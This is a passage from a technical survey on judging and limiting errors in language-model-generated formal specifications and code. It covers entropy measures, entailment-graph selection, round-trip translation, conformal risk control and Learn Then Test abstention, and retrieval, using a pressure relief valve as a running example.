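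Ganguly and colleagues then tested whether 25 measures could predict which solver answers were wrong. The table compares grammar entropy with solver agreement, which is how often the solver gives the same answer for different programs, and with a logistic regression that combines many measures. The last two columns show how much withholding answers based on the combined score reduced the error rate, and what share of answers was withheld.

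| Model and benchmark | Error rate | Grammar entropy, AUROC | Solver agreement, AUROC | Combined, AUROC | Reduction in error rate | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 22% | 0.745 | 0.742 | 0.785 | 29% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | 37% | 0.709 | 0.620 | 0.771 | 9% | 5% |
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 1% | 0.930 | 0.712 | 0.989 | 100% | 5% |
| Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 19% | 0.538 | 0.736 | 0.763 | 15% | 5% |

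The abstract reports error rate reductions of 14 to 100% "with minimal abstention", a range that leaves out the 9% for DeepSeek-V3. For the weaker models, larger reductions required withholding more answers. For Flash Lite, solver agreement alone cut the error rate by 44% while withholding 20% of answers. For DeepSeek-V3, a simple average of a few measures cut it by 35% but withheld half the answers. The researchers chose each threshold to give the largest reduction, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

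The 100% reduction appears to rest on a single error. An error rate of 1.06% matches one wrong answer in 94, in which case an AUROC of 0.930 means only that this answer had higher entropy than about 86 of the 93 right ones. No AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers decided whether high or low values meant "wrong" after seeing the results. If so, a random score would reach 0.93 on a single error about 14% of the time, and the study tried many scores. Flash Lite made far more errors on the same benchmark, and grammar entropy predicted them barely better than guessing.

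The best measure also depended on what it was used to predict. One target was whether the solver's answer would match the model's own plain-text answer. On StrategyQA, the best single measure for predicting this with Flash Lite was the kurtosis of the rule probabilities, which reflects how extreme the outliers are (AUROC 0.870). With DeepSeek-R1, it was agreement among the plain-text answers (0.825). A team would need its own labelled specifications to find out which measure works.

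Grammar entropy still looks more informative than token entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.70 for DeepSeek-V3, the only model that provided token probabilities. But grammar entropy needs rescaling before it can be read as a probability, since its ECE was 0.44 even for o3-mini on ProofWriter. It also generally rises with sampling temperature, so a threshold set at one temperature may not suit another.

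### What a small sample can miss

Any measure of disagreement describes only the specifications the model happened to write. If the model produces an interpretation with probability ε, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is

(1 − ε)^N

Sampling can reveal only the interpretations that the model sometimes produces, and it may miss the less common ones. Suppose the model formalizes the relief valve's 200 ms as a total one time in five. Five samples will all miss that interpretation with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes 14 samples, or 59 if the model produces the interpretation one time in twenty.

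Ganguly and colleagues offer a more general coverage theorem, but it is unsafe to use as stated. It gives two upper bounds on the chance of missing something and calls them equivalent:

exp(−Nε / 2H) and exp(−Nε / 2^H)

Here H is the entropy of the model's output in bits. The bounds agree only when H is 1 or 2. For H = 10, ε = 0.2 and N = 100, the first gives 37% and the second 98%.

The first bound can also be false. If a model writes one program 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, H is 0.081. The bound on the chance that 100 samples miss the rarer program is then 0.2%, but the true chance is 37%. The second bound is meant to cover every set of programs with total probability ε at once. It fails for small samples, and the theorem requires N to be "sufficiently large" but doesn't specify a minimum. If a model is equally likely to write any of ten programs, five samples always leave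 at least five unseen, so they are certain to miss some pair with a total probability of 0.2, but the bound on the chance of this is 90%. The chance that N samples miss a particular interpretation with probability ε is exactly (1 − ε)^N, which doesn't require an estimate of H.

### Equivalent and stronger formulas

Agreement between the solver's answers is weaker evidence than it seems. Ganguly and colleagues show four programs for a StrategyQA question that compares Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar. All four simply assert that the first number is larger than the second, so the solver finds each one consistent. The supporting figures have little in common. One program uses "at least 1,000,000" and "at most 500,000", and another uses 16 and 1.

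All four programs simply assert that the first number is larger than the second, so the solver finds each one consistent. Their supporting figures differ widely. One program uses "at least 1,000,000" and "at most 500,000", and another uses 16 and 1.

A stricter test checks whether the formulas are equivalent. The solver searches for a situation that satisfies one formula and violates the other, and if none exists, the two are equivalent. Grouping equivalent formulas gives a semantic entropy that doesn't require test inputs or a language model to compare the formulas.

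*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) applied this to safety rules for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. One rule says that all methods in a "stage", a deployed version of a web interface, must have logging enabled. A language model formalized this rule ten times, and the results fell into groups of four, three, two and one, with an entropy of 1.85 bits. The group of four accepts a stage that has no methods, while the group of three requires at least one. AWS treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation, so choosing the most common formula would be unsafe. The entropy shows that the formulas differ, but it doesn't identify the differences, such as how they treat a stage with no methods.

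Acar and Goldweber therefore also order the groups by logical strength. A formula is stronger than another if every situation that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but not the reverse. The result is an entailment graph, in which arrows run from stronger formulas to weaker ones. The solver builds it without interpreting the requirement.

If a team enforces a formula, the formula must be sufficient (sound), meaning that anything that satisfies it also meets the requirement. If the team relies on the formula as an assumption, it must be necessary (complete), meaning that anything that meets the requirement also satisfies the formula. The formula doesn't have to match the requirement exactly in either case.

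Two searches find the best candidates of each kind. The downward search starts from the strongest formulas and tries to weaken them. To move from a formula u to a weaker formula v, it asks a language model, called the oracle, about the situations that v adds:

Does everything that satisfies "v and not u" meet the requirement?

If u is sufficient and the answer is yes, v is sufficient too, because every situation that satisfies v either satisfies u or is one of the added situations. The upward search starts from the weakest formulas and tries to strengthen them, asking whether the requirement guarantees "v implies u". Let S be true when at least one of the weakest sufficient formulas holds, and N when all of the strongest necessary ones hold. The remaining ambiguity is then itself a formula:

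ambiguity = N and not S

Situations that satisfy S meet the requirement, and those that violate N break it. The candidates don't determine whether the rest meet it, but background information about the system can rule out some of them.

### The relief valve as an entailment graph

Suppose a model writes three formulas for the relief valve:

```
A: always (above_now implies valve_open)
T: always ((above_now and total_200) implies valve_open)
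U: always (unbroken_200 implies valve_open)
```

Here `above_now` means the pressure is above 8 bar, `total_200` means it has been above 8 bar for at least 200 ms in total over the last second, and `unbroken_200` means it has been above 8 bar for the whole of the last 200 ms. Whenever `unbroken_200` is true, the other two are also true, so A implies T, and T implies U.

The downward search starts at A. T adds cases in which the valve stays closed before the total reaches 200 ms. Both readings of the sentence allow these, so the search moves to T. U adds cases in which the valve stays closed because a dip interrupted the 200 ms. The sentence doesn't establish that these are acceptable, so a careful oracle answers no and the search stops at T. The upward search starts at U, which both readings guarantee. It can't move up to T because the sentence doesn't clearly require the valve to open after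 an interrupted 200 ms.

The ambiguity is "U and not T". It describes every case in which the valve opens after each unbroken 200 ms above 8 bar, but is closed at some moment when the pressure is above 8 bar and has been for a total of 200 ms in the last second. The piston pump produces such a case if the pressure is above 8 bar for 150 ms, below it for 50 ms and above it for another 50 ms, and the valve is still closed. The question for the engineer is, "If the pressure has been above 8 bar for a total of 200 ms in the last second, but dipped in between, must the valve be open while the pressure is above 8 bar?"

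Until the engineer answers, the controller can enforce T, which satisfies both readings. A hazard analysis that relies on the valve should assume only U.

In a third reading, the valve stays open during the dips as long as the total is at least 200 ms. None of the three formulas guarantees this, because even A lets the valve close as soon as the pressure falls. If the engineer meant this, the search should report that it found no sufficient formula.

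### How well the graphs worked

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for 20 types of AWS resource. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, wrote ten formulas per rule and served as the oracle, deciding each question by a majority of five votes. They established what each rule actually allowed by deploying configurations that followed it and others that broke it. For 44 rules, all ten formulas were equivalent. The published scores cover only the other 20, so they don't show how often all ten formulas shared the same mistake.

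Universal Self-Consistency, one of the comparison methods, prompts a model to pick the most consistent of all the candidates. The method in the last row uses the same oracle without the graph, to judge whether each formula on its own guarantees the requirement.

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejected every formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
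| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Oracle without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The entailment graph was safe in all 20 cases, while Universal Self-Consistency was unsafe in 10% and majority vote in 25%. With so few cases, its true unsafe rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The 18 exact matches are more impressive than the safety result, because a team can always be safe in this sense by enforcing every candidate at once. For the relief valve, that would mean enforcing A, which would open the valve at every brief pulse.

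A larger test used 152 statements, including altered versions of the original rules, and the oracle received no background information. A model reviewed the selected formulas and flagged 13, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 13 were too weak. Three of these formulas resulted from wrong answers by the oracle. Two of the three accepted the setting "enabled" in lower case, although AWS recognises only "ENABLED", so the data might have been sent unencrypted.

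The other ten came from a shortcut in the software, which assumes, without querying the oracle, that the strongest candidates are sufficient. In these ten cases, no candidate was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count them as cases where the method should have returned no answer, which gives a safety rate of 98.0%. Counting the formulas the software actually selected gives 91.4%. Both figures are probably too high, because the reviewer was the same model as the oracle and nobody checked the 139 formulas it didn't flag.

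### Can the oracle be trusted?

Acar and Goldweber proved that if the oracle never accepts a false step, the selected formula is safe even when the candidates are poor. Wrongly rejecting a step only makes the formula stricter than necessary, so the guarantee depends on how often the oracle accepts a false step. Their proof, which they verified in the proof assistant Lean, covers a search that also checks the strongest candidates, which the software they tested does not do.

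A solver rechecked the 30 steps the oracle had accepted on the 20 rules, taking the expert's formula for each rule as its true meaning. It found 22 steps correct and one wrong, and couldn't decide the other seven because they depended on facts stated only in plain English. An accuracy of 22 out of 23 is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the error rate extends to about 22%. Errors also accumulate along a path, so if each accepted step has a 96% chance of being correct and errors are independent, three steps in a row are all correct only 88% of the time.

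In the step it got wrong, the oracle considered cloud functions one at a time and missed a configuration in which a second function broke the rule. The mistake didn't affect the final selection.

The oracle's votes were unanimous on 86% of the steps, but this measures only how stable its answers are. A model can misread a requirement the same way five times. For example, if the oracle takes the valve's 200 ms to be uninterrupted, it will accept the step from T to U. Both searches then end at U, and the ambiguity formula shows no remaining ambiguity.

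The comparison without the graph suggests that small questions are easier for the oracle than large ones. When it was asked about whole formulas, it gave inconsistent answers on three of the 20 rules, accepting a weak formula but rejecting a stronger one that implies it. But part of the graph's advantage may come from the shortcut of accepting the strongest candidates without asking the oracle, which ensures that at least one formula is accepted. The oracle alone rejected every formula for six rules.

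A stricter oracle is not always better. *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) compared two models as judges of formalized mathematics. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B needed less calibration than GPT-4.1-mini, but it tended to give low scores and was less useful for choosing between candidates. Such a model, used as an oracle, might rarely approve an unsafe step, but it would often leave the engineer with a formula as strict as A.

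The ambiguity formula has had little practical testing. The solver found no remaining ambiguity in 13 of the 20 rules and couldn't decide on the other seven because the background information was in plain English. Acar and Goldweber haven't yet tested whether asking people the resulting questions leads to better specifications.

### Translating back into plain language

Another check is to have a model translate the formula back into plain language and compare the result with the requirement. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes this direction as easier, because a formal statement always contains enough information to write the informal one, while the reverse isn't always true.

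*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) automates the comparison by adding a third translation. A model formalizes the requirement, translates the formula back into plain language, and formalizes that text again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation changed the meaning, and a model examines all four texts to identify which. The paper calls agreement "necessary but not sufficient" for a faithful translation.

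In the relief valve example, the model might write U, translate it back as "the valve shall be open once the pressure has stayed above 8 bar for 200 ms without interruption", and formalize that sentence as U again. The round trip succeeds even though the engineer meant 200 ms in total, because it only tests whether the later translations preserve the meaning of the first formula.

Monty, the system in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, uses back-translation to choose between candidates. It compares the original statement and the back-translation clause by clause in both directions, which can reveal missing and added conditions. It also checks how each candidate behaves when it runs. Tests that removed parts of the system in turn indicated that the clause comparison was useful for choosing candidates.

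Some round-trip tests are much weaker because they check only whether a proof assistant accepts the formulas. In *ITPEval* (2026), five models translated theorem statements into a formal language, back into English and into a formal language again. Rocq and HOL Light accepted about a third of the formulas at both formal steps, Lean 4 about 11%, and Isabelle only 4.3% at the last step. These differences may reflect the models' skill in each language more than whether the meaning survived.

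Comparing candidates and translating them back catch different problems. If some valve formulas follow the uninterrupted reading and others follow the total, an equivalence check detects the disagreement, while a round trip on any one of them may well succeed. If they all follow the uninterrupted reading, the equivalence check finds nothing, but the back-translation contains the words "without interruption", which aren't in the requirement, and an engineer who reads it can object. This works only if the translator states the condition explicitly. A model that has seen the original sentence may repeat its ambiguous wording, so it is safer to give the translator only the formula and the definitions of its variables.

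## Abstention: when to withhold an output, and what can be guaranteed

Abstention means withholding an output or sending it to a person, and coverage is the share of outputs not withheld. Models often fail to abstain when prompted to, so it is safer to use a separate rule that accepts an output only if its confidence score is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how serious an undetected error would be.

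### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an undetected error, c the cost of a review and d the share of errors that a review catches. Accepting the output without review costs (1 − p)L on average. Reviewing it costs c, plus (1 − p)(1 − d)L for the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

If an undetected error costs 1,000 times as much as a review and reviewers catch every error, only outputs that are more than 99.9% likely to be correct should skip review. If reviewers catch half of the errors, the threshold falls to 99.8%, because each review prevents half as many errors on average.

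*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a related rule that sets the target error rate among accepted outputs to the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. Here that would be 0.1%. But the rule limits only the average error rate, so it can accept outputs that should be reviewed. Suppose half of the outputs are never wrong and the other half are wrong 0.15% of the time. Accepting everything gives an average error rate of 0.075%, which meets the target. But accepting an output from the worse half has an expected loss of 1.5, while reviewing it would cost only 1.

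### Why scores are least tested near 1

The cost rule needs accurate probabilities above 0.999, where the usual measures are not very informative. If every output scores 0.999 but only 99% are correct, the expected loss from each unreviewed output is 10, ten times what the score implies, yet ECE is only 0.009, which looks excellent. Checking such a score directly takes thousands of labelled outputs, more than a small benchmark such as HumanEval can provide.

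AUROC can also hide the problem. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, that 90 of the 100 wrong ones score below every correct one, and that the other ten score above every correct one. AUROC is 0.90, but because the ten highest-scoring outputs are all wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate among accepted outputs below 10 in 910, or 1.1%.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in practice. Its four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered general and medical questions, with thresholds tuned for target error rates between 5% and 30%. With Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 on general questions, but many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores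 could not bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly everything. With a threshold tuned to a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above that target. Combining entropy with a probe trained on correctness labels generally helped. The study tested short answers from small models, but even its strictest target, 5%, is fifty times as high as 0.1%.

### Conformal risk control

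A team can also choose a threshold without assuming the score is an accurate probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works with any score, although the team will have to withhold more outputs if the score is a poor guide to correctness.

The team first collects n outputs with correctness labels, called the calibration set. For each possible threshold, it counts the outputs that are wrong but would be accepted. Call this number k. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

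(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The chance that the next output is both accepted and wrong is then at most α. The added 1 stands for that next output, whose label is unknown, so the rule assumes the worst. If the next output is no different in kind from the calibration set, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, and at most a share α of them are accepted and wrong.

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong outputs. Even with no wrong outputs, the formula requires at least 99 cases for a target of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, no threshold qualifies, so the rule withholds every output.

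The guarantee covers the share of all outputs that are accepted and wrong, which can differ greatly from the error rate among accepted outputs. For example, a rule meets a 1% target if it accepts 5% of outputs and a fifth of those are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the error rate among accepted outputs is more useful, since anyone can see whether the model answered. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, 75% of the answers their method accepted were correct. The method's bound treats the accuracy observed on the calibration set as the true accuracy, which is risky when the set is small.

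The original method cannot simply switch to this error rate, because it requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. In the example with ten wrong outputs at the top, raising the threshold increases the error rate among accepted outputs from 1.1% to 100%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to such cases by adding a term to the limit:

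2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is left out, and E[K] is its average over possible datasets. If E[K] is 5, a target of 1% with 999 calibration cases becomes a limit of about 2%. The paper's definition of the loss also implies a division by coverage that the published formula seems to omit. With that division, the limit would be about 3% if the rule accepts half of the outputs. A team must estimate K from its own data, so this guarantee is less firm than the original one.

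### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle the error rate among accepted outputs more directly, by treating the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The team lists its candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each one, it tries to reject the hypothesis that the error rate among accepted outputs is above α. If the threshold accepts m calibration cases and k of them are wrong, the p-value is

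P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k)

A threshold's p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate among accepted outputs were exactly α. The threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ, the tolerated risk of passing a threshold whose error rate is above α. The team tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. It can then use the lowest threshold that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among outputs accepted at that threshold is at most α.

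The fixed order lets every test use the full δ, whereas a simple correction for testing 1,000 thresholds in any order would divide δ by 1,000. But if the strictest threshold accepts too few cases to pass even with no errors, the procedure stops without certifying anything. A team can avoid this by using the scores alone to choose a starting threshold that accepts enough cases.

If none of the accepted cases is wrong, the p-value is (1 − α)^m. At 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

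m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

The table gives the number of accepted cases required, including when some are wrong.

| Errors among accepted cases | To certify an error rate below 1% | To certify an error rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

These counts are minimums, and a good system can easily make an error within them. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the target, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 cases is only 22%. The counts also exclude withheld outputs, so a rule that accepts half of the outputs needs about 600 labelled cases to yield 299 accepted ones. With HumanEval's 164 problems, even a perfect result could certify only that the error rate is below about 1.8%. Generating ten programs per problem wouldn't solve this, because programs for the same problem tend to fail together, so they are not independent cases.

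Both methods assume that future work resembles the calibration set. Learn Then Test requires independent cases from the same distribution, while conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that any trained model involved must also stay fixed. A new model version, programming language or type of requirement therefore needs a new calibration set. Public benchmarks are a poor choice for this set if the model saw their solutions in training.

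The labels matter as much as the number of cases. If the labels come from weak tests, the certificate bounds only how often outputs fail those tests.

### The least that any rule must withhold

A strict target forces a team to withhold many outputs even if its score ranks them perfectly. Let μ be the error rate over all outputs, α the target among accepted outputs and a the share withheld. Accepted outputs contribute at most α(1 − a) to the overall error rate. Withheld outputs contribute at most a, which happens when all of them are wrong. Therefore

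μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, and so a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With an error rate of 20% and a target of 1% among the outputs released, at least 0.19/0.99, or about 19%, of outputs must be withheld. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, so meeting the same target there would require withholding at least about 65% of its outputs.

Kotte proves a more general version that also covers partly correct outputs, and suggests checking this minimum before trying to certify anything. Withholding no more than the minimum requires a score that ranks nearly every wrong output below the correct ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding about 62% of all answers, compared with a minimum of 21%. If a score has no relation to correctness, the accepted outputs are wrong as often as the rest, and the only way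 to meet the target is to withhold everything.

### Refusing whole coding tasks

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, applied Learn Then Test to code. Their system, CodeRefuser, decides whether a model should attempt a task at all. To label a task, they run many generated programs on the benchmark's tests and calculate the chance that three random programs would all be wrong. If c of n programs pass, this chance is

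H@3 = C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The model should refuse the task if H@3 is above 0.2. This is a lenient limit for anyone who will use just one program. If 58% of the programs for a task are wrong, three random ones are all wrong only about 0.58³, or 20%, of the time, so the task is still acceptable.

New tasks have no benchmark tests, so CodeRefuser has the model write 64 programs and 64 tests, and groups the programs by their outputs. One version refuses the task if no group is large enough, and another refuses if the semantic entropy is too high. Before grouping, CodeRefuser removes tests on which many programs crash and some of those on which the programs disagree most, because these may be invalid. For example, a test might give a negative input to programs for Fibonacci numbers, which correct programs can handle differently.

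This filter could be harmful when a requirement is ambiguous. For the relief valve, it might remove the pressure trace with a dip, and all ten functions would then appear to agree.

The study calibrated the thresholds on 60% of the tasks in each benchmark and tested them on the rest. The table shows the results for the version based on group size, with the filter. "Refusals justified" is the share of refused tasks that had an H@3 above 0.2. "Bad tasks refused" is the share of all tasks with an H@3 above 0.2 that the system refused, calculated from the paper's precision and F1 scores. Newer models have long since replaced all four models tested.

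| Model | HumanEval, refusals justified | HumanEval, bad tasks refused | MBPP, refusals justified | MBPP, bad tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72% | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73% | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 92% | 92% | 79% | 80% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 61% | 72% | 69% | 58% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise the first of these measures, since a system can refuse every bad task by refusing everything. In safety work, however, the bad tasks that get through matter more, and with Qwen2.5-Coder more than half of the bad tasks got through. CodeRefuser still clearly beat the alternatives. With DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, a perplexity score gave the same results as refusing every task. With Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP, perplexity had to refuse over 80% of tasks to meet the risk limit, while grouping by behaviour had to refuse about 30%.

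The formal guarantee limits the average risk over all tasks to 0.2, with 90% confidence, but it counts every refused task as zero risk. If the system refuses half of the tasks, the average H@3 among those it accepts could be as high as 0.4. The paper also describes the guarantee as if it applied to each new task, which Learn Then Test does not establish.

The paper reports that thresholds calibrated on MBPP transfer well to HumanEval. This holds for some models, but with Qwen2.5-Coder the share of justified refusals fell from 73% to 41%. Both benchmarks consist of short Python problems, so moving from one to the other is an easy test of transfer.

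### Certificates that are rare and do not transfer

Kotte ran the largest test of such guarantees discussed here, on structured extraction and question answering instead of code. Six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters extracted names from text, filled in JSON records, and answered factual and multiple-choice questions. The test covered 716 configurations, combining these models with eight datasets, up to six confidence scores and targets of 5% to 20%.

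The most successful of the three main statistical tests certified only 80 of the configurations, or 11%. Of these, 72 were among the 88 configurations in which the loss varied little, as with JSON records, where the average error rate was about 3%. Average error rates on the other datasets ranged from 33% to 80%, so meeting a strict target would have required withholding a large share of the outputs.

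The certificates were reliable when the new data came from the same source. None of the 80 certified configurations exceeded its target on held-out data, and across five random splits, only one of 409 did.

The choice of statistical test also affects how many cases certification requires. One of Kotte's tests, based on Hoeffding's inequality, certified 51 configurations. It works for any loss between 0 and 1, but would need 18,445 accepted cases without an error to certify a 1% error rate at 95% confidence. The exact binomial test needs 299, so it is much better when labels are pass or fail.

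Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example calibrating on news articles and testing on social media posts. The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. When the threshold for Qwen2.5-3B was calibrated on trivia questions and applied to real search queries, 56% of the accepted answers were wrong. In the two transfers that met the target, the thresholds accepted almost no outputs.

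This was a severe test because the models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. At those rates, any rule would have had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of outputs. Moving between two similar engineering projects may do less damage. But the original certificate cannot show whether the error rate has changed, so the team has to label some new outputs to find out.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

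An online method adjusts the threshold as it learns which accepted outputs were wrong. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, developed one that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer, even if the kind of question changes over time. Each verdict also applies to every lower threshold, since those would have accepted the same answer.

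The guarantee applies only over a long run. Over T rounds, the number of errors above the target grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average excess per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an average excess of at most 0.001 takes a million rounds, with quick feedback after each.

Feedback rarely comes that quickly in safety work. The relief-valve fault appears only when the pressure pulses, perhaps long after installation, and by then many other functions may have passed the same threshold. A lack of incident reports doesn't show that the valve is correct, since the dangerous conditions may not have occurred yet. Automated tests give quick feedback, but they can be based on the same misreading as the model's output.

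Engineers could instead review a random sample of accepted outputs before release. At an error rate of 0.1%, reviewing 100 outputs a month would find about one error every ten months, even if the reviewers missed nothing. That is too slow for choosing a threshold, although the reviews could reveal a large increase in errors.

Kotte also tried online adjustment on the 16 transfers, and 14 again exceeded the target at every step size. This is weak evidence against the approach because the update, as printed, lowers the threshold after an error and so accepts more outputs. A different monitor, which also received verdicts on withheld outputs, met the target in all 16 transfers by withholding outputs whenever it could not certify a threshold. On easier data it accepted 65% to 97% of outputs. Using this monitor in engineering would require checking every output, including those it withheld.

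Kotte proves that no method with feedback only on accepted outputs can guarantee its error rate if conditions may change in any way. Such a method learns whether an output is correct only after accepting it, so if the first output it accepts is wrong, its error rate at that point is 100%. The same argument seems to apply to a method that gets feedback on every output, since it must also decide before the feedback arrives. Feedback can keep the average error rate under control, but it arrives too late to change the decision about the output it concerns.

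### A rare, severe fault

Conformal risk control and Learn Then Test both give guarantees about a population of outputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. Learn Then Test's guarantee is more specific about the calibration set, but it still limits only the error rate over all accepted outputs.

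Suppose that one in 1,000 accepted controller functions has a fault like the one in the relief valve, and that no other errors occur. A calibration set of 299 accepted functions has a 74% chance of containing no faulty ones. In that case, Learn Then Test correctly certifies an error rate below 1%. But if the team accepts 10,000 functions, it should expect about ten to have the fault, and the certificate does not help identify them. If an undetected error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the expected loss equals the cost of reviewing all 10,000 functions. If an error costs a million times as much as a review, the expected loss is 1,000 times the cost of reviewing them all, even though the certified bound still holds.

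A team can include severity in the calculation, at a price. Conformal risk control accepts any loss with a known maximum B, and the rule becomes

(sum of losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

To keep the average loss below 1, the loss assigned to a review, the team needs at least 999 cases if the worst error has a loss of 1,000, and at least 999,999 if it has a loss of a million. The team can also certify critical functions separately, so that safe display code does not lower the measured error rate when interlocks are faulty. If a tenth of the accepted functions are interlocks, the team would need about 2,990 accepted functions to get 299 interlocks. Even then, the certificate would limit the error rate among generated interlocks, which is not the same as meeting the integrity targets that safety standards set for equipment in service.

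A proof guarantees something about a single output, so it doesn't matter how rare the fault is. If the specification is faithful, the function that resets at a dip will fail verification, even if it is the only faulty one in 10,000. An unfaithful specification can let the function pass, but an engineer can at least read the specification and check it. A certified error rate includes nothing specific to this valve that an engineer could check.

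## Mitigation: retrieval, checking and repair

A confidence score doesn't change the output it describes. To let fewer errors through, a team can get the model to produce fewer false outputs, catch the ones it produces, or correct them. The table shows which of these each method does.

| Method | Aim | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | Fewer false outputs | Passages the search misses or the model misreads, and omitted exceptions |
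| Domain training and structured inputs | Fewer false outputs | Faults in unfamiliar designs, with no warning |
| Compilers, tests, simulators and provers | Catching | Anything the checker doesn't cover |
| Repair from error messages | Correcting | Faults that produce no error message |
| Asking the engineer | Fewer false outputs | Ambiguities that nobody notices |

### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation adds relevant passages from a standard, data sheet or code base to the prompt, so that the model can copy a detail such as a register address instead of guessing it. Software splits these sources into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the question in the same way and selects the passages with the most similar numbers.

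*GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on the US manual for traffic signs and signals, using a system that also records which sections, figures and tables refer to each other. At least one relevant passage was among the first five retrieved for 87 to 88% of 150 questions. Claude Fable 5, the best of 12 models, earned full marks for correctness, completeness, support and citations on 80% of the questions. It did so on 76% of the 120 questions with an answer in the manual and on 29 of the 30 without one.

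Most of the lost marks were for omitted definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations. On text questions, the answers scored 99.3% for support from the evidence but only 89.5% for completeness. Retrieval seems to have left few invented facts, but an answer that gives a rule without its exception can still lead to a bad design, and checking for unsupported statements won't catch the omission. GPT-5.6 graded the answers, and people checked only the grades in which it had low confidence. Models are often overconfident, so some wrong grades may have gone unchecked.

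The system looks up every citation in the manual and rejects any that refers to a section that doesn't exist. This catches invented section numbers, but not citations to real sections that don't support the claim.

The accuracy of retrieval-based answers depends heavily on the search method. In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 140-page rulebook of a student racing-car competition. One task was to quote a rule, given its number. GPT-4o scored 0.88 for word overlap with the correct text when it had the whole rulebook, but only 0.19 with 15 short passages from a simple search. A rule number has little to do with the rule's meaning, so a search by meaning easily misses it. Searching images of whole pages, which keep the headings and layout, raised the score to 0.61. The newer GPT-5-mini scored 0.95 with both this search and a keyword search, but 0.05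 without any document, so its score depended almost entirely on what the search found.

Better retrieval helped less when the task was to list every rule about a part such as the suspension. The best version scored only 0.56. Retrieving a fixed number of pages may miss some of the rules. Models also misread what they receive. The best version was right 82% of the time about whether an engineering drawing complied with a rule, and the main difficulty was finding the right component in the drawing.

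For the relief valve, a search based on the requirement would probably return the valve's data sheet, but the useful passage describes the piston pump, which the requirement doesn't mention.

*SoK* (2026) lists further causes of false output despite retrieval, including passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer and documents that contradict each other. An agent that searches repeatedly can also base one step on a false statement from the step before. Having the model check its own answer may catch some of these errors. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), retrieval alone had a factual score of 60.8 on engineering questions, and retrieval with self-checking had a score of 71.4.

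### Training and structured inputs for hardware code

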